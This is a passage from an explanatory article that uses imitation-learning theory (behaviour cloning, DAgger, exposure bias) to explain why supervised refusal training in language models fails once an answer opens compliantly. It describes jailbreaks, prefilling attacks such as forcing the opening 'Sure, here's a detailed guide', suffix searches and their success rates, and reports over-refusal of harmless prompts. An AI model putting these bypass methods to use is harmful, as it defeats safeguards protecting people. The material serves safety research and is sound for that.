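# Exposure bias and on-policy sampling as an explanation for weak points in learned refusal

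## How language models are trained to refuse

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies that release such models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or burglary. The models mostly refuse harmful requests that are stated plainly, but this training has a weak point. Once an answer has begun in a compliant way, the model often goes on to comply. One explanation comes from the theory of imitation learning, which studies how a machine learns a task by copying an expert. A learner that has copied only correct behaviour has not practised correcting its own mistakes, so one mistake can lead to more. In text generation, this mismatch between correct training examples and the model's own fallible output is called exposure bias. Whether it explains the weak point in refusal depends on how models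 write and how developers train them.

### Writing one token at a time

The unit of text is the token, a word or a fragment of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a special token that ends the answer. With $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

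$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For language models, as *From r to Q* (2024) explains, the state is all the tokens so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The chosen token fully determines the next state, which is the current text with that token added.

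It is reasonable to call the text so far a state because the probabilities of the next token depend only on that text. Given the same prompt and the same first five tokens of an answer, the sixth token has the same distribution whether the model sampled those five or a person typed them in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten tokens of answer allow $10^{50}$ different states for a single prompt, so any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them.

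A coarser description than the token-level one treats the complete answer as one action and the prompt as the only state. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning, presents both descriptions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models, mostly uses the coarser one because the model usually receives one reward per answer. The token-level description is more useful for refusal because the problem starts partway through an answer.

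### Supervised refusal training

A model fresh from its first training, on a huge collection of text, merely continues text. Lambert's example is a model that meets a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this text-continuer into an assistant by training it on fixed, pre-written answers. To teach refusal, developers add harmful prompts and pair each with a written refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

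$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{general}} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$$

$N$ is the number of examples in the training set $\mathcal{D}$, which combines ordinary instructions with good answers ($\mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}$) and harmful prompts with refusals ($\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$). The formula is the cross-entropy loss. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Only the answer's tokens count, because the usual practice, as Lambert describes it, is to mask out the prompt so that the model does not learn to write users' questions.

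For the refusal "I cannot help with that", the loss contains one term for "I" given the prompt, one for "cannot" given the prompt and "I", one for "help" given the prompt and "I cannot", and so on. At each position, the preceding tokens come from the written refusal, regardless of what the model would have generated.

Models begin to refuse after training on relatively few examples of refusal. Lu and colleagues mixed 1,000 prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o into 20,000 ordinary examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two open models from 2024, on the mixture. Both models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, such as a question about killing a Python process. Researchers call this side effect over-refusal.

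Refusals that models learn this way tend to be alike. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two models of the same generation 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information", while the most common five-word opening for ordinary instructions appeared in only about 1% of answers.

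Recent recipes use more varied targets. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an open model, NVIDIA first assigned each safety prompt a type of response, such as a refusal with a short explanation, helpline information, or an answer to only the harmless part of the request. It then generated matching reasoning and a final answer. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA kept those roughly 45,000 English examples and added translations into six languages, for about 135,000 examples in all. The loss has the same form whatever the style of the target, and every example is still a response that somebody judged good from its first token to its last.

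### Reinforcement learning on harmful prompts

In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies a harmful prompt but no answer. The model writes several answers, known as rollouts, and a scoring procedure gives each a reward. Training then updates the model's parameters to make higher-reward answers more probable and lower-reward ones less probable.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the simple scoring rule that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. One scoring model rates the safety of the answer, $s$, from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness, $h$, on the same scale, and the reward is the product $h \cdot s$. An answer with a severe violation has $s = 0$, so it gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low $h$, so a refusal that gives a reason and offers a harmless alternative gets a higher reward. Both ratings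 use only the prompt and the final answer. The reasoning that the model writes before its answer is not scored separately, although the answer depends on it.

Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The aim is to maximise the average reward over answers that the model samples, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$. Changing $\theta$ changes which answers turn up, and the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ converts this dependence into something a computer can estimate from samples. The result is the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters:

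$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[A(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The advantage $A(x,y)$ is the reward minus a baseline, so it is positive for answers better than expected and negative for worse ones. If the baseline does not depend on the answer, subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

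The sum in this formula has the same log-probabilities as the supervised loss, but here the model itself generates $y$, and the weight $A$ can be negative. SFT raises the probability of the answers in its training data, and other answers become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. RL can directly lower the probability of an answer that the model gave.

For the baseline, many developers now use other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for mathematics problems. It avoids a second large model whose only job is to predict the reward. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and answer $i$ receives the advantage

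$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the basic version, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose a model answers a harmful prompt sixteen times, refusing fifteen times and complying once, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The mean reward is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so each refusal receives an advantage of about +0.26 and the compliant answer receives about −3.9. The update therefore strongly pushes down the probability of every token in the compliant answer, including its innocuous first words, and slightly pushes up the probability of each refusal.

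If all sixteen answers to a prompt are refusals, each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. *RePO* (2025) names this as a limitation of GRPO, and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) observes more generally that learning stagnates when the sampled answers are too alike. NVIDIA's engineers addressed the problem through their choice of prompts for *Nemotron 3 Super*. They dropped prompts that the model already handled correctly every time after SFT. For safety, they ran an automated attack against an early SFT-only version and kept the modified prompts that most often succeeded.

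The full GRPO objective also limits how fast the model changes. It caps the gain from making any one token much more or less likely in a single round, and it subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the current model and a reference copy, typically the model as it was after SFT. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning omit this penalty.

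### On-policy and off-policy training

Training is on-policy when its answers come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another source or an earlier version of the model. SFT on written refusals is off-policy, while the policy gradient above is on-policy because it averages over answers drawn from $\pi_\theta$.

Real systems only approximate the formula. In the training of *Nemotron 3 Super*, some processors generated answers while others updated the model, and new parameters could arrive in the middle of an answer, so a single rollout could contain tokens from different versions of the model. NVIDIA kept the generating copy at most one step behind the latest one. Lambert describes these algorithms as on-policy in their derivation and slightly off-policy in practice. The difference caused by a one-step lag is tiny compared with the difference between a model's own answers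 and refusals that somebody else wrote, and the term "on-policy" ordinarily includes such systems.

On-policy training can use feedback on each token instead of a reward for the outcome. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* went through a further stage of on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes an answer and a specialised teacher model gives its probability for each token. The student's probabilities then shift towards the teacher's at the states the student itself reached. A developer can therefore change the source of the answers and the kind of feedback independently. SFT and RL differ in both, so an experiment that compares them does not by itself show which difference caused a result.

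Production models usually get both SFT and RL. Yuan and colleagues describe using SFT to instil the desired behaviour in GPT-5 and RL to refine it, and both Nemotron models had safety data in each stage. Lambert reports that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, and that their makers do not publish the full details. Researchers can therefore rarely attribute a released model's refusals to SFT or RL alone.

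### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an attempt to get an answer that the model's training should prevent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts meant to circumvent refusals. This covers the many attacks that reword a request to hide its purpose, set it in a fictional story or break it into harmless-looking parts. The model then starts its answer from a prompt unlike those in its refusal training and may never begin to refuse. Wording matters even without an elaborate disguise. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It refused the more suspicious-sounding version and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

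Other attacks leave the request unchanged and alter the start of the answer. In the simplest, called prefilling, the attacker writes the first tokens of the answer, or of the reasoning before it, and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can do this, and some commercial interfaces have also allowed it, as Anthropic's did for Claude in 2024. Some attacks change only the prompt but still aim to make the model begin its answer with compliant words. They use a search procedure to find a string that, when appended to the prompt, makes the model most likely to write an opening such as "Sure, here is".

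Experiments on such attacks mostly report one of two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under an attack. The safety score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge, now usually another language model, rates as safe. When both use the same answers and the same yes-or-no judge, they add up to 100%. Figures from different papers are harder to compare because judges and thresholds differ. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, grade harmfulness from 1 to 5 and count scores of 3 or higher as harmful.

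In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. It declined, starting with "I cannot fulfill your request." If the request stays the same but the beginning of the answer is fixed as "Sure, here's a detailed guide", a model of this kind becomes much more likely to write the guide. Across 330 harmful requests, the attack success rate for the models they tested rose from near zero to over 50% as they fixed more tokens of a harmful answer.

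Those models are now outdated, but the question they raise is not specific to them. Why does a model continue a harmful answer when it is given the opening words, instead of refusing? The full request is still in the context, and the model refuses it when no opening is supplied. Nothing in how the model generates text forces it to continue. After "Sure, here's a detailed guide", or after any later sentence, it could write that, on reflection, it will not help with a burglary.

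## Compounding errors in imitation learning and in text generation

Roboticists ran into a similar problem long before chat models existed. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network on recordings of a human driver's steering, so that it could steer a vehicle from camera images. His method, behaviour cloning, is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats each recorded state and the expert's action in that state as one supervised training example. SFT on written refusals has the same form, with the text so far as the state and the next token of the refusal as the expert's action.

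Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, illustrates the problem with a simpler case, a car in a video game. The trained controller predicts the human driver's steering accurately on recorded images, yet it soon drives off the road. After a small error, the car drifts from the middle of the road, and the screen shows a view that hardly ever appears in the recordings because the human driver stayed in the middle. The controller has learned little about such views, so it is more likely to err again and drift further. Bagnell rules out other common explanations, since a linear predictor is flexible enough for the task, its error on held-out recordings is close to its training error, and a much larger set of recordings does not help.

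### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this observation into a theorem. Take a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and an expert $\pi^*$ that always chooses the same action in the same state. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$. The learner $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step, measured on the states that the expert visits. Supervised training makes this number small, and a test on held-out expert data estimates it. The theorem is

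$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2.$$

To derive the bound, let $e_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step $t$ on the expert's states, so that $e_1 + \dots + e_T = \varepsilon T$. Until its first disagreement, the learner acts as the expert would and so stays in the expert's states. The probability that it has disagreed at least once by step $t$ is therefore at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$, which is at most $\varepsilon T$. Because $\varepsilon$ covers only states that the expert visits, it gives no information about how the learner behaves after that first disagreement, so the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at every later step. The expected extra cost is then at most $\varepsilon T$ at each step and at most $\varepsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other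 from the number of steps over which the effects can last.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, a learner whose mistakes did not affect later steps would make one mistake on average. The theorem only bounds the extra cost at 100, which is no help because failing at every step also costs 100. The actual cost depends on what happens after a mistake. If the learner has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it completes all 100 steps correctly with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, and the expected number of bad steps is $\sum_{t=1}^{100}(1 - 0.99^t)$, also about 37.

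Some tasks come much closer to the ceiling. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with three states. The expert moves from the start to a good state and stays there, collecting a reward of 1 at each step. The learner agrees with the expert in the good state but sometimes goes from the start to a bad state, where it keeps choosing the wrong action and earns nothing. With the numbers above, the learner always makes the wrong first move. Its error on the expert's path is still only 1%, because it would agree with the expert at the other 99 steps, but it never reaches those steps and loses all 99 points of reward.

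Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case by Matti Kääriäinen that is nearer to text generation, since each output becomes the input for the next prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

or about 29 for the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$. The formula fits a sequence of zeros and ones in which each correct output depends on the one before, so that one slip inverts everything after it until a second slip happens to invert it back.

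| What follows a mistake | Expected loss over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Later steps are unaffected | 1 |
| Outputs stay wrong until another mistake reverses the first | 29 |
| No recovery, with mistakes equally likely at every step | 37 |
| No recovery, with the one mistake at the first step | 99 |

All four learners have the same 1% error on the expert's states, so a test on expert data would give them the same score.

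### DAgger

More expert data may not help, because most of it resembles the data already collected. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed this with Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A controller trained to imitate a human player kept falling off the track, and training it on more of the player's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller trained to imitate it often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert was never in.

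To learn recovery, the learner needs to see what the expert would do in the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The first remedy from Ross and Bagnell was to train a separate policy for every step. The learned policies run for the first $t-1$ steps, the expert takes over at step $t$, and its action there becomes training data for policy number $t$. This works in principle but is impractical for long tasks. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy instead:

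1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the developer records every state it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The developer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
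5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The expert's labels in step 3 do not steer the run, so if the kart is heading for the edge, it carries on, and the dataset gains a series of pictures of the approaching edge with the correct steering for each. In an optional variant, the expert takes control some of the time in early rounds so that the data does not fill up with hopeless situations that a better policy would never reach. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a tutorial, presents DAgger as behaviour cloning with interactive data collection added. The training is still supervised, and there is no reward. The on-policy distillation of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is similar, with a teacher model in place of the expert.

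In the kart game, Ross and colleagues used one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, per round. After five rounds the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. According to Bagnell, the cloned controller failed three or four times a lap. The Mario controller learned to free itself from obstacles after getting stuck against them in earlier rounds. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

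The bound for DAgger rests on a simpler theorem. Suppose that a policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, this time on the states that *the policy itself* reaches. Suppose too that a single wrong action, with the expert in charge from then on, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon T.$$

This follows from handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time, beginning with the first of the $T$ steps. Each handover changes who acts at only one step. The expert and learner disagree at that step with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and a disagreement adds at most $u$ to the total cost because the expert still handles the remaining steps. The $T$ handovers together therefore add at most $u\varepsilon T$.

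The quantity $u$ limits how much one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can steer back to the middle of the road within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and $u = 3$, the extra cost is at most 3. If the first mistake sends the car over a cliff, even a perfect driver cannot recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is $\varepsilon T^2$ again. Training on the learner's own states therefore helps only where an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

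DAgger's guarantee has further conditions. The expert must be available to label every state collected. At least one policy of the chosen type must agree with the expert on nearly all of those states, including those from early rounds, when the learner is still clumsy. The training method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches the loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues prove this for strongly convex losses, but the losses used to train neural networks are not strongly convex. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, with enough data in each. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that one of the policies produced during training is good, not necessarily the last. Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well in practice even when these conditions do not strictly hold.

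Ross and colleagues also tried DAgger on handwriting recognition, which is closer to language. A program read about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. When training always supplied the correct previous letter, the program got 83.6% of letters right. Training on its own guesses with DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain is much smaller than in the games, probably because each guess affected only a small part of the next input and the program could still use the image of the next letter to recover from a wrong guess. A language model has no such image, and apart from the prompt it conditions only on text it has already written.

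### Exposure bias

In 2015 two groups applied these ideas to neural text generation. Training at the time, like SFT today, always gave the model the correct preceding words. This practice, called teacher forcing, left the same gap between training and generation.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed closing the gap gradually. Early in training, the model sees the true previous token. As training goes on, the procedure more often replaces that token with one the model generated. Bengio and colleagues reported significant gains on several tasks and used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning competition.

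Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the mismatch exposure bias, because the model is exposed only to the training data and never to its own predictions. They also explained that DAgger does not carry over directly, because it needs an expert who can name the best next word after any prefix, and a dataset of finished sentences does not provide one. Scheduled sampling trains the model on its own prefixes without an expert by keeping the original sentence as the target whatever the model has written. This can teach the wrong thing, because the targets do not show how to recover from those prefixes. In their example, the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" again.

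Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. The model generates a sentence and receives a reward for its overlap with the reference, so nobody has to specify the right word at each position. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words or more, a randomly initialised model would almost never generate a good sentence, so they started with a model trained by ordinary supervised learning and gradually increased its use of its own predictions during training. The method beat teacher forcing and scheduled sampling on summarisation, translation and image captioning when each model chose its most probable word at every step.

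That result does not show how much harm exposure bias had caused, because the new method changed both the prefixes and the objective. The new objective was the same overlap score used in the evaluation. A model could improve because it was trained on its own prefixes, because it was trained directly on the evaluation score, or both.

### Measuring the accumulation of errors

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the effect directly in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They showed that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular choice of loss, then applied imitation learning theory to it. The total error over $T$ tokens is $\varepsilon T$ if errors do not build up and $\varepsilon T^2$ in the worst case. They measure the damage from exposure bias as the percentage by which the total error exceeds $\varepsilon T$.

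The measurement needs an expert that can give next-token probabilities for any prefix. As a stand-in, Arora and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with additional training on Wikipedia articles. The learner was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The error at a state was the average log-ratio between the expert's and the learner's probabilities for the next token, known as the KL divergence. They gave the learner the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages, let it continue each up to a length of 512 tokens, and compared the error on its own text with the error on the original text.

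The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. The excess error was 61% when the software always picked the most probable token, 39% when it sampled from the model's probabilities, and 25% when it sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Always picking the most probable token also produced the worst text, including one continuation that kept repeating a sentence about the breaking of a blockade. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts human text, was a poor indicator of this problem. Its logarithm correlated nearly perfectly with the error per step on human text (0.9997) but only weakly with the error per token on the model's own text (0.40).

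These figures are better evidence that errors compound than that they compound severely. Over 500 tokens, the worst case would be 500 times the minimum, but the measured totals were 1.25 to 1.7 times the minimum. The bound also does not strictly apply, because it requires a loss of at most 1 per step and a log-ratio has no upper limit. The stand-in expert was trained on human text, like the model it was used to evaluate, so its own probabilities are doubtful on strange machine-written passages. Some of the excess may therefore reflect differences between two GPT-2 models on text that neither can continue well.

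He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had been more sceptical in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They reasoned that if a model's own prefixes damage its writing, it should write better when it continues a human prefix. They trained a language model on Wikipedia text, had it continue both human prefixes and its own, and divided the quality of the continuations from human prefixes by the quality of those from its own. A ratio well above 1 would mean serious exposure bias, and a ratio that rose with prefix length would mean that errors compound.

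He and colleagues found neither. With BLEU, a score for overlap with human text, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words. In a separate test that compared next-word probabilities, model-written prefixes caused a loss of about 1% or 2%. They then deliberately damaged the prefixes. Shuffling the words of human text did hurt the continuation, with a ratio of 1.06 for 20-word prefixes and 1.10 for 60-word prefixes. But the model still wrote fairly good sentences after shuffled text, and produced some basic structure even after random words. They called this self-recovery.

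The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. BLEU counts matching short runs of words, so it can miss a passage that is fluent but incoherent, while a log-ratio can be very large at a few positions where the model gives almost no probability to a word that is likely under the expert. Arora and colleagues also generated hundreds of tokens and found the largest excess error with decoding methods that avoid randomness, whereas He and colleagues used plain sampling and much shorter prefixes. Both results are compatible with a small effect that builds up over long passages and gets much worse when the model starts repeating itself. Both papers also used models that are old and tiny by today's standards, and the small 2019 models that recovered from shuffled words had no special training to do so.

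"Recovery" in these experiments means a return to fluent text. That is the wrong standard for refusal, because a model that fluently finishes a harmful answer has still failed to refuse.

### Log loss and the length of the task

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the belief that behaviour cloning must do worse as tasks get longer. The classical theorem assumes an error rate $\varepsilon$ and bounds the harm it can do. They instead worked out how well the learner performs after training on $n$ complete demonstrations with log loss, the same cross-entropy loss used in SFT.

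Their measure of success compares whole trajectories. Let $P^*(y)$ be the probability that the expert produces the complete answer $y$, and $\hat P(y)$ the probability that the learner does. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

$$D_H^2(\hat P, P^*) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{\hat P(y)} - \sqrt{P^*(y)}\right)^2,$$

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no answer in common. Suppose that the learner picks the policy with the lowest log loss from a finite set $\Pi$, that this set contains the expert's policy, and that the $n$ demonstrations are independent. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

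$$D_H^2(\hat P, P^*) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the expert is deterministic and no trajectory can cost more than $B$ in total, the learner's extra cost is at most a constant times $B \cdot D_H^2$. The number of steps $T$ does not appear in either bound.

For text, this is easy to check by hand. A deterministic expert has one answer $y^*$ for each prompt. The log loss of that answer, summed over its tokens, is $L = -\log \hat\pi(y^* \mid x)$, so the learner reproduces the whole answer with probability $e^{-L}$. If $L = 0.05$, it does so 95% of the time, whether the answer has ten tokens or a thousand. Let $p = 1 - e^{-L}$ be the probability of departing from the answer anywhere. Even if every departure incurs the maximum cost $B$, the expected extra cost is at most $pB$. The squared Hellinger distance here is $2 - 2\sqrt{1-p}$, which is at least $p$, so the extra cost is at most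 $B \cdot D_H^2$.

This is consistent with the classical theorem. A learner with a 1% error at each of 100 steps has a total log loss of about 1 and departs from the expert's answer 63% of the time, so by the newer measure it has not learned the task. For a well-trained learner, $p$ is small and the average error per step is about $p/T$. Substituting this for $\varepsilon$ in $\varepsilon T^2$ gives $pT$, which is the newer bound with a cost of up to 1 per step, since then $B = T$. The older analysis does not account for the additional training data in a longer demonstration. The choice of log loss also matters. Janson's learner, which always makes the wrong first move, has an error rate of only 1%, but its log loss is infinite because it gives the expert's first action a probability of zero.

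Any remaining dependence on length comes from how the costs add up. If every step can cost up to 1, the bound grows in proportion to $T$, as DAgger's does when recovering from a mistake adds little cost. If the complete answer gets a single verdict, as in most safety scoring, $B$ is 1 and the bound does not depend on length. Foster and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, consulting the expert during training cannot in general improve on behaviour cloning with log loss. In their tests on simulated control tasks, including an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the task, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly.

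The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. It is weaker when the expert might give any of several answers to the same prompt. The performance gap between the learner and the expert is then bounded by a multiple of $D_H$ instead of its square, so halving the bound can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The term $\log|\Pi|$ measures how much there is to learn, and it grows with $T$ if each step needs its own policy. Language models avoid the most obvious form of that problem because they use the same parameters at every position. The most demanding assumption is that the set of policies contains the expert. The smallest GPT-2 cannot write like Wikipedia's contributors however long it trains, so the theorem does not rule out the accumulation of errors that Arora and colleagues measured. A short, standard refusal is far easier to copy, so the theory gives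 good reason to expect supervised training to work for plainly stated harmful requests, as it did for Lu and colleagues.

All of these results concern the states the learner reaches when it acts on its own. The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound is a worst case over what might happen in the learner's own rollouts, and the Hellinger bound is an average over those rollouts. Neither covers a state that an adversary picks. Suppose a model fails on one harmful request in a thousand and begins an answer with a certain compliant phrase once in a million. Even if it always complied after that phrase, this would add only one millionth to its failure rate, too little to show up in any bound on the average. But an attacker who types the phrase into the answer can put the model in that state every time. DAgger doesn't protect against this either, because the expert labels only the states that the learner reaches,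 and there is a 99% chance that 10,000 rollouts never reach this one.

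## The case that supervised refusal training never teaches recovery

The argument from imitation learning carries over to refusal if a compliant opening counts as the learner's first mistake. The written refusals correspond to the human driver's laps, and an answer that begins "Sure, here's a detailed guide" is already off the road. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's account of that training method, makes the same argument about any language model that learns from a teacher's text. For refusal, the argument has four premises:

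1. Refusal data pairs harmful prompts with answers that refuse from the first word.
2. The supervised loss therefore has no term for any state that combines a harmful prompt with a compliant prefix.
3. In such states, the model behaves much as it did before safety training.
4. RL samples answers from the model itself, so it reaches some of these states, penalises answers that go on to comply and rewards answers that turn back.

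If all four premises hold, a model trained only on written refusals will refuse well but recover badly, and RL will improve its recovery. The premises come from different authors, and some of the links between them are inferred.

### Support for the premises

Qi and colleagues point out that people do not naturally write an answer that starts to help and then refuses. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, add that people tend to put a rejection at the start of a reply and that annotated data reflects this habit. Models copy it too. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests, every refusal began with "I", and 96% of the refusals began with "I cannot fulfill". Qi and colleagues found that a Gemma chat model from 2024 opened with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases.

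This premise describes usual practice, but developers can also write supervised examples that begin harmfully and then refuse, as Qi and colleagues did in a later experiment. The premise is also less certain for models that reason before they answer. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. In one example, the reasoning begins by restating a question about stealing wallets, and the refusal comes afterwards. Kim and colleagues did not require the reasoning to be perfectly safe. Such data may therefore include reasoning that initially favours helping and then changes to refusal, but this isn't guaranteed.

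The premise about the loss follows from the formula, since every term for a harmful prompt conditions on part of a written refusal. Training does affect the point where the two kinds of answer divide, because raising the probability of "I" as the first token lowers the probability of "Sure". One token later, after "Sure", the loss has no term at all. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to the prompt $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Then

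$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \cdot 1 = 0.$$

This model never gives the harmful answer unprompted and always completes it once somebody supplies the first token.

Real models may not behave this way, because all states share the same parameters and training on one state can change behaviour in another. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests at any point in an answer, or it could learn only to start its answers to them with "I cannot". Written refusals fit both rules equally well, but the ordinary examples in the training set may favour the narrower one. Many helpful answers open with "Sure" or "Here is" and then continue, so the model learns to continue after such openings. The third premise depends on whether it also does so when the prompt is harmful, which is an empirical question.

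Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, attribute the mismatch to the training procedure rather than to who wrote the data. They examine a method in which the model writes refusals when instructed to refuse, a filter keeps the safe ones, and the model is then trained on those with SFT. The text is in the model's own style, but Fu and colleagues still class the training as off-policy because the demonstrations are fixed. They focus mainly on the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often comes with safety training, and mention exposure bias as a known weakness of off-policy SFT that on-policy distillation reduces. Extending their diagnosis to recovery from compliant openings is a further inference.

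Kim and colleagues contrast SFT on static reasoning from a larger model with RL, which searches the model's own samples for high rewards. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) similarly contrast fixed supervision with a reward on sampled answers, and report that RL suppresses unsafe exploratory reasoning. Neither group set out to show that RL teaches a model to recover from a bad opening. Qi and colleagues expect that it mostly will not, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal will rarely sample any other opening.

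### How much turning back matters

A simple calculation shows why recovery matters so much more under attack than in ordinary use. Let $q$ be the probability that an answer to a harmful request opens compliantly, and let $r$ be the chance that the model turns back at each of the next $m$ tokens. If an answer that has not turned back by then counts as harmful, the share of harmful answers is

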